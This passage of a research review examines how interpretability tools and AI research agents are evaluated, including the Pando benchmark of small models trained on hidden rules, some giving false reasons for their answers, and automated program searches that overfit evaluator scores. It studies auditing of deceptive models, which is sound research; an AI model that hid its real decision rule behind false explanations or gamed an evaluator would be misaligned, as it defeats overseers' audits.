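Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score measures readability for people, but there is some reason to expect overlap between what language models and people find readable. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and Goldstein ran experiments with 3,800 people, who predicted a model's output more accurately when they could see its workings and it had few features. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) had people work through decision trees,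 logistic regressions and neural networks by hand. According to the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), that study's main result was that models become harder to interpret as the number of operations grows. Many of the evolved models have a fixed limit on the length of their descriptions, which should help people as well as language models.

But the readability score covers only text. An EBM's curves are easy to view as graphs but become long tables as text, and EBMs scored poorly. People who could see the graphs might prefer an EBM to several of the evolved models.

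Being able to predict a model's output also doesn't guarantee better decisions. People in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments were no better at following a transparent model when it was right, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), explanations didn't even help people predict the outputs of a linear text classifier.

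Researchers disagree about how well language models can stand in for people in such studies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a trained model as the reader, citing earlier evidence that this kind of score correlates with human judgments of usefulness. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated one human study with seven language models and reproduced most of its conclusions. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested 14 models on five studies and got more mixed results. In a study of which explanations help people improve a classifier, 12 of the 14 models tended to agree with the human ranking, but the agreement was clearly better than chance for only five.

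Kenny and colleagues also work out when a language model will rank two explanations correctly. Let H be the average human score for an explanation and e the language model's error in estimating it. If people do better with explanation 1 than with explanation 2, the language model is certain to agree as long as

|e₁ − e₂| < H₁ − H₂

The model can be far off on both explanations and still rank them correctly if its errors are similar. In one of the human studies, people scored 63.6% with one type of explanation, 61.4% with another and 59.0% with none. A language model that overestimated all three scores by 20 points would still rank them correctly, but an extra error of 3 points on one of them could change the order.

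A search would magnify such errors because it keeps the descriptions with the highest H + e, and so favors those that are unusually easy for language models compared with people. AlphaEvolve's search could similarly favor probe designs that scored well by luck.

Language models can also answer without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. On several datasets, the language models were right more than 70% of the time when given only the task and the class names. Half of the classifier outputs in the test were incorrect, so always giving the true label would score 50%. Singh and colleagues' tests mostly avoid this shortcut, because a reader can recognize little from feature names like x₀.

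When Poché and colleagues then hid the class names, an "explanation" that only revealed which class each label stood for beat every real method. This is similar to printing the answers in a model's description. They recommend including such a baseline in any test of this kind to show how much of a score comes from leaked answers.

Singh and colleagues hope that better simulations of human users will eventually measure human readability automatically. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) gives some reason for caution. It compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people in conversations with AI agents, and found that the simulated users were too cooperative and that more capable models were not reliably more realistic. Those conversations were not about interpretability, so the results may not carry over. A more informative study would give people the evolved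 models' descriptions and the same 157 questions, then ask them about models fitted to real data.

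## A research agent trying to improve on gradient attribution

In the readability tests for Agentic-imodels, a language model used a printed description to predict what a simple model would do. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on neural networks that come with no description. They trained small language models to follow hidden rules, then measured whether interpretability tools helped another language model predict their decisions. They also had Claude Code try to build a better tool. It tested 78 versions in about 25.5 hours for about $600, and the best slightly outperformed the strongest existing tool.

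### Models with planted rules

Each model answers one kind of yes-or-no question: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a movie, or whether a request violates a policy. Every input has ten named fields. Five are numbers, such as price, and five have two possible values, such as Toyota or BMW. The hidden rule is a decision tree that tests one to four fields, and the number of fields it tests is called its depth. A rule of depth 3 might answer yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

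The team trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion weights. Each copy learned its own rule from 100,000 examples, and the team kept only copies that followed their rule on more than 95% of new inputs. The training examples used about 1,000 phrasings, and the test used one the models had never seen.

The models also differ in whether and how they explain their answers. One third of them learned to follow each answer with a faithful reason, and another third learned to answer without giving a reason. The remaining third learned to give the right answer with a false reason, taken from a second rule that shares no fields with the real one.

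In the test, GPT-5.1 receives ten random inputs with the model's answers, plus one tool's output for those inputs. It proposes a rule to explain the model's answers, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 other inputs. The main score is the share of those 90 inputs on which GPT-4.1's answer matches the model's. A second score, field F1, measures how well the proposed rule identifies the right fields.

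### The elicitation confounder

An auditor who works out a hidden rule with a tool's help might have learned the same thing by asking the model. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder. They control for it with three kinds of explanation, which determine how much an auditor can learn by asking.

They also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the ten examples, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input, and Y the model's answer to it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

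0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The last term, the conditional mutual information, measures how much W reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X.

The proof starts from the fact that the best predictor always picks the likelier answer, so its accuracy is ½ plus the average distance between ½ and the probability it gives to "yes". Adding W can't raise accuracy by more than the average amount it shifts that probability. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, this average shift is at most the square root in the formula.

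The limit is loose. The formula allows a gain of 5 points from only 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while an evenly balanced yes-or-no answer contains 0.69 nats. The limit is most useful when the mutual information is zero, because the tool then can't help the best predictor at all.

The result means that a search can't add information about the answer by filtering, reformatting or combining a tool's outputs. To raise the best possible accuracy, it has to find a new signal. But because GPT-5.1 is not the best possible predictor, a search can still raise its accuracy by presenting the same information more clearly.

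### Which tools helped

Two of the tools use gradients. Plain gradient attribution takes the gradient of the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", then adds up its size over the tokens in each field. RelP does the same with gradients modified using coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, the method with the gamma rule described earlier. *RelP* (2025) introduced it as a fast substitute for activation patching, which replaces a network's internal values one at a time and records the effect on the output. In tests on eight models, including Gemma-2-2B, RelP matched real patching more closely than a plain gradient approximation did on the "Mary and John" task.

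The other main tools were SAEs, circuit tracing and the logit lens. Circuit tracing draws a graph of how features influence one another between input and output. The logit lens translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they would produce at the end. For some tools, the team tested several versions and reported the best one.

| Information added to the ten examples | No explanation | False explanation | Faithful explanation | Field F1, no explanation |
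|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7% | 78.7% | 79.4% | 78.4% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 77.6% | 75.8% | 73.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 74.9% | 72.0% | 63.2% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 75.5% | 72.8% | 62.1% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 75.5% | 70.7% | 60.2% |
| The model's own reason | 76.4% | 73.1% | 81.8% | 65.7% |
| Nothing | 75.0% | 75.0% | 73.0% | 61.6% |

The first three numeric columns show accuracy, with error bars of about ±2 points. When explanations were absent or false, the two gradient tools raised accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 points, and the other tools did not reliably help. When explanations were faithful, asking the model worked better than any tool.

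RelP helped more with finding the right fields than with predicting answers. For rules of depth 4 without explanations, it raised field F1 from 34.0% to 56.7% but accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%. A tree of that depth has 15 splits, and knowing which fields matter doesn't reveal the thresholds or how the fields combine. RelP helped most when examples were scarce, adding about 10 points with three examples instead of ten.

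Another baseline makes the accuracy gains harder to interpret. A simple program draws 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that disagree with the ten examples, and lets the rest vote. Its accuracy was 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with false ones, the latter almost the same as RelP's. The program has the advantage of knowing that the rule is a tree. Still, its results suggest that GPT-5.1 doesn't get everything it could from the examples, so a tool that beats GPT-5.1 alone hasn't necessarily added information. (According to the paper, this program uses only the examples, but Zhong and colleagues' code repository lists gradients as its tool. If it does use them, the comparison says much less.)

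### What the tools measured

The tools' raw scores provide more direct evidence. For 80 of the car models, the team used each tool to score the importance of each field, then examined what explained the variation in the scores. A useful score should depend on whether the field is in the hidden rule. If it depends mainly on which field is being scored, regardless of the rule, it reveals little about the decision.

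| Score | Variance explained by which field it is | Added by the field's value | Added by whether the field is in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Most active SAE features | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| SAE features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |

The logit lens gave "price" an average score of −1.7 and "mpg" (miles per gallon) −10.2 when neither was in the rule. Being in the rule raised a field's score by only about 0.4, so GPT-5.1 would see "price" near the top for almost any car model. RelP, by contrast, gave fields outside the rule an average score of 4.1 and fields in it 12.5.

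The team also compared cases where a field was in the rule with cases where the same field was not. RelP gave the higher score to the case with the field in the rule about 90% of the time, compared with 85% for plain gradients. SAE scores did no better than chance. However, those scores depend on written descriptions of SAE features, so they would miss a feature that tracks the rule but has an unhelpful description.

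### Seventy-eight variants

The search used car models without explanations, and its starting program combined plain gradients with the model's own reason for each answer. Claude Code could change the program as long as it used only the ten given inputs. It could test a version on four models in about four minutes or on 40 models in about 35 minutes. It used another 66 models twice for held-out checks.

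The four-model test was very noisy. Claude Code noticed that the same program could score 83.5% on one run and 77.3% on the next, and switched to the 40-model test without being told to. It later ran that test several times for each version.

These are the main steps:

| Time | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Plain gradients and the model's own reasons | 78.0% accuracy |
| 5 minutes | Use RelP instead of plain gradients | +0.8 points |
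| 52 minutes | Compare each field's values for yes and no answers | +0.7 points |
| 3 h 44 min | Suggest one-field rules that fit the examples | First version to beat RelP on 40 models |
| 7 h 21 min | Tell GPT-5.1 to check its rule against every example | Not given |
| 7 h 56 min | Tell GPT-5.1 to start with a simple rule | +0.6 points |
| 14 h 41 min | Mention the top field when asking the model for its reason | Not given |
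| 21 h 21 min | Show only the top four fields and shorten the reasons | Not given |
| 25 h 32 min | Fix a bug | None; 83.4% accuracy |

Only the switch to RelP, an existing method, replaced one internal signal with another. Most of the other changes helped GPT-5.1 use the information it already had. Claude Code also discarded more than 45 ideas, including SAE features, attention weights, hidden states, the logit lens and probes, none of which provided a useful new signal.

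People intervened 22 times, mostly to set up the work or restart it. After 21 experiments with small changes, they told Claude Code to "try more radical approaches", and it came up with the one-field rules. After 49 experiments, they encouraged ideas from first principles. Claude Code then spent four and a half hours trying other internal signals, all of which made the results worse. People never suggested a specific change that worked, but they gave Claude Code permission to edit more of the code, which made the switch to RelP possible.

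The team then compared the final version with RelP on the full set of models:

| Models | Accuracy: RelP / final version | Field F1: RelP / final version |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, no explanation | 80.7% / 82.7% | 80.1% / 85.0% |
| Movies and policy violations, no explanation | 79.2% / 80.6% | 77.5% / 80.5% |
| All scenarios, false explanations | 78.7% / 79.5% | 75.6% / 77.5% |

The gains carried over to the two scenarios the search had not used. They were smallest for models with false explanations, perhaps because the final version still reads the model's own reasons. The new scenarios use the same kind of decision tree, and the one-field rules suit trees well, so the method might not transfer to other kinds of rule.

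Most of the accuracy gains are within the error bars, which are about 2 to 4 points either way. These bars overstate the uncertainty about differences between methods, because much of the variation comes from some rules being harder than others, and every method was tested on the same rules. Comparing the methods model by model would be more precise.

Variation between runs would remain another source of noise. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, ran the RelP version five times on one model with a rule of depth 3 and got accuracies between 47% and 87%. On a model with a one-field rule, all five runs scored 100%. If half of the 80 car models varied as much as the depth-3 model and the rest did not vary, the average would still have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points between runs, so a 2-point lead from single runs would be weak evidence.

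On the project's website, the lead over RelP is only 0.6 points (82.3% against 81.7%). The website's numbers are higher than the paper's for most tools, apparently because they include the ten inputs GPT-5.1 has already seen. In the blog post *Pando: A Controlled Benchmark for Interpretability Methods*, a member of the team says the search "performed very similar to mere RelP".

### Why the search gained so little

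Zhong and colleagues suggest that larger gains may require substantially new methods. But the agent may also have been too weak to find an improvement, the starting program may have steered it toward small changes, or the search may have been too short.

There was probably more to find. A tree of depth 4 has 16 endpoints, and if all are equally likely, ten random examples miss any given endpoint 52% of the time. Someone who knew every field and threshold but had to guess the answers at the missed endpoints would be right about 74% of the time, compared with 60.8% for RelP. At depth 3, the figures are about 87% and 70.9%. Better information about thresholds could therefore help a good deal, even if little more can be gained from the importance scores.

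One of the team's examples shows that GPT-5.1 could also make better use of the signal it has. The true rule depended on color, horsepower and drivetrain, which had the three highest importance scores, but GPT-5.1 wrote a rule that used only drivetrain and color and was right 75% of the time. The instruction to start simple, which had raised the average score, may have hurt here.

The network's weights determine every answer, so they contain all the missing information. Claude Code proposed changing the values of the input fields to see how the model responded, which would probably have worked very well. The team ruled this out because every tool had to use the same ten inputs. That rule is sensible for comparing tools, but it means we learn little from the search about how well an auditor could do with free access to the model.

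Starting from a program based on gradients and the model's own reasons may have limited the search. Most of the successful changes refined that program, and the agent tried to replace its signals only late in the search, after encouragement. Running the search several times from different programs would show how much the starting point mattered. A longer search might also help, but most of the reported gains came in the first eight hours.

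The team could easily test the agent's ability on a known improvement by removing RelP from the code, blocking access to papers about it, and seeing whether the agent reinvents it from plain gradients. If it didn't, its failure to find something better than RelP would be weak evidence that nothing better exists. Success would be harder to interpret, because the agent might remember RelP from its training data. It would also be useful to compare the agent with human researchers given the same time and tools.

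Two other experiments could measure how much room for improvement is left. Telling GPT-5.1 the correct fields would show how much better field identification could raise accuracy. If accuracy hardly rose, a search should look for thresholds instead. The team could also train a decoder on thousands of new planted models to predict each rule from a tool's raw output. If the decoder predicted answers better than GPT-5.1, that would show the output contained usable information that GPT-5.1 had missed.

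The blog post treats the small gain as mild evidence that Pando is a good target for research, because changing the prompts alone made little progress. This evidence would be more convincing if several different searches had also failed. In June 2026, the scoreboard on Zhong and colleagues' website had no entries from other groups.

### Damaged models and easy rules

Only one other group, Wang and colleagues, appears to have reused the models since. They found that learning the hidden rules had damaged the models' other abilities. Eighty of the car models scored about 14% lower than the original Gemma on ordinary conversation. A language model could also distinguish their mathematical reasoning from the original's about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

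Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules with a different training method, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. This did much less damage. When they reran nine of the tools and baselines, the logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. On one model, accuracy with the logit lens rose from 56% to 76%, and "BMW" now appeared near the top of the lens's output in most of the cases where the brand led to a "no".

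These results suggest that the logit lens did poorly in the original test partly because of how the team trained the models, though they don't establish that it would generally beat GPT-5.1 with no tool on less damaged models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also reports that interpretability results depend strongly on how researchers train their test models. Zhong and colleagues had tried mixing general text into the training data and found that this didn't help the weaker tools. But the mixed models that Wang and colleagues checked were even worse at conversation than the others, so that experiment doesn't show how the tools would do on less damaged models.

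Some of the rules were also simpler than intended, because a tree can test two fields even when one of them never changes the answer. In the 80 car models, half of the trees of depth 2 and a tenth of those of depth 3 depended on only one field. Field F1 accounts for this by counting only fields that change the answer, but the results for each depth still mix easy and hard rules.

A rule planted in a two-billion-weight model is very different from the motives an auditor might look for in a much larger one. Pando's inputs name every relevant field, so a gradient tool only has to add up scores for a few words. Real reasons for a decision may not correspond to particular words. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether a tool's benefit on planted behavior transfers to naturally arising behavior.

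Zhong and colleagues argue that the failures are still informative, because tools that can't handle such a simple setting are unlikely to work in a real audit. This assumes that the setting is easy for every kind of tool. The SAEs came from the original Gemma, and the team did not adapt them to the models with planted rules, so the SAEs may have no features for those rules even if they work well for concepts Gemma learned in its original training.

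## How well program searches and research agents generate, read and judge ideas

Claude Code's small gain on Pando does not show whether a more capable agent would have done better. Several studies from 2026, mostly on tasks outside interpretability, measure how well language models generate ideas, interpret experiments, and judge which ideas are worth testing.

### What evolving programs gain

A program search can raise its score by finding a new algorithm, choosing better constants, combining known ideas, or overfitting to the evaluator. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these four sources of improvement. They recorded 121 searches of 100 rounds each, using four search systems and five language models, on six mathematical tasks and ten from programming contests. Several of their tests give evidence about where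 the gains came from, but they don't estimate how much each source contributed.

A language model sorted every edit into one or more of nine types. In a sample of 200 edits, its labels exactly matched a researcher's 74.5% of the time. Changing constants was the most common type, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds ratio was 1.55 for replacing a core part of the algorithm and 3.58 for adding or removing a software library. If edits in general helped 20% of the time, those ratios would correspond to about 28% and 47%. The library figure is uncertain because it comes from only 104 edits, and library changes were the only label on which the language model failed the comparison with the researcher.

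When a language model replaces the core of a program, the label given to that edit doesn't show whether the model invented the new method or recalled it. Swapping a slow search for a textbook formula gets the same label as inventing a formula.

The test of constants is more revealing. Pelleriti and colleagues treat a program as a structure s with adjustable constants θ, and define

tuning gap = final score of the search − best score of s(θ) over all θ

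If tuning the constants of a program from partway through a search matches or beats the search's final result, tuning would have been enough from that point on. The team took 36 programs from the middle of searches and used a standard optimizer to adjust a handful of constants in each, with 24 trials per program. This improved 22 of them. The team compared 15 of the tuned programs with the final results of their searches, and 13 did at least as well. In one geometry problem, the search had finished at 0.521, while tuning an earlier program gave 0.886. The searches had found the structures that the optimizer tuned, but many of their later rounds on mathematical problems were an inefficient way to choose constants.

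Contest problems come with a public score and a private test, which makes overfitting easy to measure. The searches optimized the public score. When the team rescored 30 results on the private tests, nine had improved on the starting program, nine had become worse, and twelve hadn't changed. Most of the losses were small, but one system, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610 rating points on a problem where another, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606.

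About 30% of the lines of code the searches added were lines they had deleted earlier. Pelleriti and colleagues describe these lines as byte-identical, but explain in their appendix that the figure also includes lines that came back with different numbers, comments or spacing. The share grew during almost every search, though some growth was inevitable because deleted lines accumulate.

On one contest problem, the format of the edits affected how often a model reused old lines with new numbers. Such lines made up 20% of the code changes when the model edited the program piece by piece, and 2% when it rewrote the whole program each time. AlphaEvolve normally edits piece by piece, so some of the 2,500 attempts in its search for a better Gemini probe may have reused old lines with new numbers.

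The team also reran the prompts behind 36 breakthroughs ten times each. The language models almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs reached a median of 76% of the original breakthrough's score. This doesn't establish the team's conclusion that the gains are broadly reproducible, because the program before the breakthrough may already have scored more than that, in which case a typical repeat would have lowered the score.

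### The language model and the search procedure

Pelleriti and colleagues studied existing searches. Berghaus (2026), in *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector*, varied the language model and the search procedure while keeping the task, starting program and prompt fixed. The task was to write a short program that flags unusual stretches in a time series, such as readings from a sensor that has frozen. During the search, the evaluator planted artificial anomalies in ordinary data and checked whether the program found them. Berghaus then tested the winning programs on real anomalies from two benchmarks, TSB-AD and TAB.

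In three of the searches, a language model repeatedly edited one program and could see every earlier attempt. The fourth used ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system similar to AlphaEvolve. Each search ran twice, once for single series and once for data with several channels, for about 100 rounds each time. The table gives a detection score from 0 to 100, which is higher when a program's strongest alarms coincide with real anomalies. The TSB-AD columns are averages over datasets.

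| Search | TSB-AD, single series | TSB-AD, several channels | TAB, single series | TAB, several channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, simple loop | 53.9 | 35.2 | 31.9 | 49.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, simple loop | 29.2 | 37.1 | 23.6 | 46.0 |
| MiniMax-2.5, simple loop | 39.6 | 26.8 | 25.3 | 39.0 |
| MiniMax-2.5, evolutionary search | 40.8 | 29.2 | 29.4 | 43.9 |

Berghaus concludes that the language model mattered more than the procedure. Changing the model moved the score by up to 25 points, and changing the procedure by at most 5. But each search ran only once per setting, and the comparison of procedures used only MiniMax-2.5. Chance could easily explain why GPT-5.6 Terra did worse on single series than MiniMax-2.5, a smaller open model. Berghaus finds neither procedure consistently better, although evolutionary search has the higher number in all four columns here.

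The procedures produced different kinds of program. The prompt called for one new principle and discouraged combinations of standard methods. The simple loops mostly followed these instructions, but evolutionary search ended both times with a weighted mix of standard signals. Berghaus suspects that this is because ShinkaEvolve shows the language model several different programs at once and often prompts it to merge them. The search then keeps an addition if it improves the score, however untidy the program becomes. Such a mix is inconvenient in an anomaly detector, but it would be a more serious flaw in an attribution method, because a weighted sum of several kinds of importance has no clear meaning.

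Berghaus also checked whether the best detector was a rediscovery. The program that Opus wrote for single series describes the rhythms in each stretch of data with 19 numbers. It then measures how far those numbers are from their normal values, allowing for how they usually vary together. All of these techniques were already known. When Berghaus kept the distance measure but replaced the 19 numbers with catch22, an established set of features for time series, the score fell from 53.9 to 28.4. The closest published detectors scored 35.0 or less.

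These tests show that the combination is better than the most similar known alternatives, though they can't prove that nobody had thought of it before. The same kind of substitution would work for interpretability methods. For instance, a researcher could replace the altered encoder in Claude's redesigned SAE with an existing encoder of the same type and measure how much worse the SAE performs.

### Reading an experiment

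An agent that improves a method has to work out what its experiments mean. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill directly on SAEs. In each of its 20 tasks, the agent gets a concept, such as Portuguese text or reports of clinical symptoms, and has to find which of 131,072 features represents it best. The SAEs come from two layers of the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT.

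The agent writes its own test texts and sends them to a tool, which can list the most active features or measure particular ones. A careful agent would include texts that could expose a wrong answer, such as an English paragraph about Portugal. It can revise its texts any number of times before submitting one feature. The team then scores that feature on texts and prompts the agent has never seen.

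The first score compares how prominent the feature is with a reference feature chosen in advance. If r is the average rank of the submitted feature's activation among all features on texts about the concept, and r* is the reference feature's, then

Rank = 100 · 2r* / (r + r*)

A reference rank of 2 and a submitted rank of 6 would give 50. The second score, which measures selectivity, uses the probability A that a text about the concept activates the feature more than a control text does:

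Selectivity = 100 · max(0, 2A − 1)

For the third score, the team adds the feature's direction to the model's activations as the model generates text, and GPT-4o rates how strongly the concept appears in the output from 0 to 4. The team subtracts the higher of two baseline ratings, one for ordinary output and one for output with a random direction added, then divides the difference by 4 and multiplies by 100. The overall score is the average of the three scores.

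| Feature chosen by | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |

These agents had the best overall, rank and steering scores among the ten the team tested. The leading agents were nearly as good as the reference at picking features that separate the concept from everything else, but their features had only about half as much effect on the model's output as the reference's.

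Tan and colleagues' "Expert" reference consists of features from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. No experts attempted the tasks, and some of the reference features were already presets for steering. The agents' tool measured only activations, so an agent couldn't check what its feature did to the model's output. The steering gap therefore reflects missing feedback as well as any lack of skill. The team also chose the intervention strength differently for the reference and for other features, which makes the comparison less exact.

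Mistakes in reading the measurements are better evidence of a weakness, because the agents had the numbers. While looking for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 sensibly wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English. It then submitted a feature with an activation of 3.81 on the Portuguese sentence and 4.50 on the English one. The feature scored 13.9 overall and had no effect on the model's output. On the clinical task, GLM-5.2 wrote a patient history without any symptoms as a control. Its chosen feature had an activation of 70.25 on that text, which GLM-5.2 dismissed as negligible. The feature was probably detecting the format of medical records.

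Opus 5 did much better when it searched for a feature that represents cats. One candidate responded to sentences about cats at 32.92, but Opus 5 also tested it on "Copycat killer", which gave 44.00, and "Catalytic converter", which gave 24.54. Opus 5 correctly concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat" and rejected it.

More experiments didn't reliably lead to better choices. Kimi K3 wrote 39 texts and tested 32 features per task on average, while Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 83 texts and tested 67 features but scored 6 points lower overall. In both failures above, the agent designed a good control but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

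### Choosing between proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can judge which AI safety research ideas are worth the effort before any experiments are run. Each of its 92 questions presents two research proposals, both written by Claude Opus 4.6, and a model has to predict which one an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

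Researchers disagree about proposals, so the correct answers took some effort to obtain. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, discussed them in pairs, and revised their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed with colleagues only 53% of the time, close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments made with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. Models did poorly on the benchmark even though it contains only these easier choices.

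Even a perfect judge would fall short of 100% against such labels. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that every researcher picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

Setting this equal to 0.77 gives q of about 0.87, so a perfect judge would match about 87% of the labels. A model that matched 60% of the labels would pick the better proposal about 64% of the time.

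It isn't certain that Fable 5 did better than guessing. With 92 pairs, luck gives a standard deviation of about 5 points. If each of the 19 models tested had followed its own consistent but irrelevant preferences, the best would also have been expected to score about 60%. Fable 5 did show signs of real skill, though. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions.

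Those figures imply that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, in which both proposals answered the same question. A score that far below chance suggests a consistent mistake. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models apparently did so anyway. Models improved by 17 points on these pairs when the team removed the question. Many also changed their verdicts when the team swapped the order of the two proposals.

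A reader of the LessWrong post *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models used few tokens and couldn't search the web. That seems right, and it means the benchmark tests quick impressions. Nobody carried out the proposals, so we don't know which would have worked.

Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap with researchers, partly because Fable 5 did better on pairs with different research questions. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure the same skill, had models predict how quickly papers would gain citations. The models did badly at that too, but the post suggests that citations may be a poor measure of a good idea.

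### When a score corrects mistakes

Agents have done much better at research with a measurable goal. In the work mentioned earlier, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents reduce ten safety failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, also found a model ahead of human experts. They gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested designs experiments and draws conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, writes and runs the code. This keeps programming skill from deciding the result. The measure is

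multiplier = computation the best expert needed / computation the model needed for the same score

The team recruited 24 experts and used the best attempt on each problem as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and an average run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, so the models have recently improved mostly by reaching a good result with fewer experiments.

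This looks inconsistent with SAEScientist-Bench, since a model in TasteVal also has to interpret its results. The likely explanation is that TasteVal's score limits the damage from a misreading. If a model draws the wrong conclusion from one experiment and builds on it, the next result will probably be disappointing, and the model can change course. An agent in SAEScientist-Bench that misreads a control submits its feature and gets no further feedback, and TASTE doesn't involve any experiments.

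The age of the models is another possible explanation, because Opus 5.5 is newer than the Claude models in SAEScientist-Bench and TASTE. Running Opus 5.5 on both benchmarks would show how much this matters. To test the role of the score directly, researchers could give the same agents the same task with and without a running score. In SAEScientist-Bench, they could let half of the agents try steering before they submit.

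TasteVal also doesn't test how well models choose problems, which TASTE tries to measure. Jaffe and Sherburn include picking interesting problems in their definition of research taste, but they give every model its problem in advance. A model could therefore be excellent at improving a given metric without being able to tell which metrics are worth improving.

### What this means for interpretability methods

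Searches for interpretability methods resemble TasteVal when they have a reliable score, as with the Gemini probes or SAEs on synthetic data. Agents should be good at raising such scores, and both searches produced large gains. The origin of those gains also fits the results from Berlin. AlphaEvolve arrived at using a maximum, which people had already tried in probes, and most of the SAE changes came from Chanin's code and suggestions or from older papers.

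Most of these searches lack the obvious baseline of tuning. Before crediting a search with a new structure, a team could adjust the constants in the starting program and a few intermediate ones for about two dozen trials, then compare the results with the winner. For the Gemini probe, this would show how much of the final program's advantage came from its gates and extra terms. The trials would need the same protection against noise as the search, or the best of them would look better than it is.

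The errors in SAEScientist-Bench are a more direct warning, because the agents were doing interpretability research. A short program could prevent some of these errors by rejecting any feature that responds more strongly to a control than to the concept. Opus 5 would then have had to keep looking for a Portuguese feature. Agents could still design the controls, which they often did well. Deciding what a feature represents is harder to automate when no one has named the concept beforehand, as is usually the case with a new SAE.

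Models judge proposals badly, and this matters more when tests are slow or expensive. Suppose that one idea in 50 improves a method. An agent that picks ideas at random needs 50 tests on average to find an improvement. At 20 minutes each, as on Chanin's synthetic benchmark, 50 tests take about 17 hours on one graphics processor. If each test costs $1,000, as a proper evaluation on a language model easily can, the search costs $50,000.

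Now suppose the agent considers two ideas before every test and runs the one it judges more promising. If it recognizes the better idea 60% of the time, it needs about 42 tests. At 77%, the researchers' level in TASTE, it needs about 33. The higher accuracy saves roughly $9,000 in the expensive case and three hours in the other. Poor judgment therefore matters less at first on synthetic benchmarks, but someone still has to choose which of the winning ideas to test on a real model.
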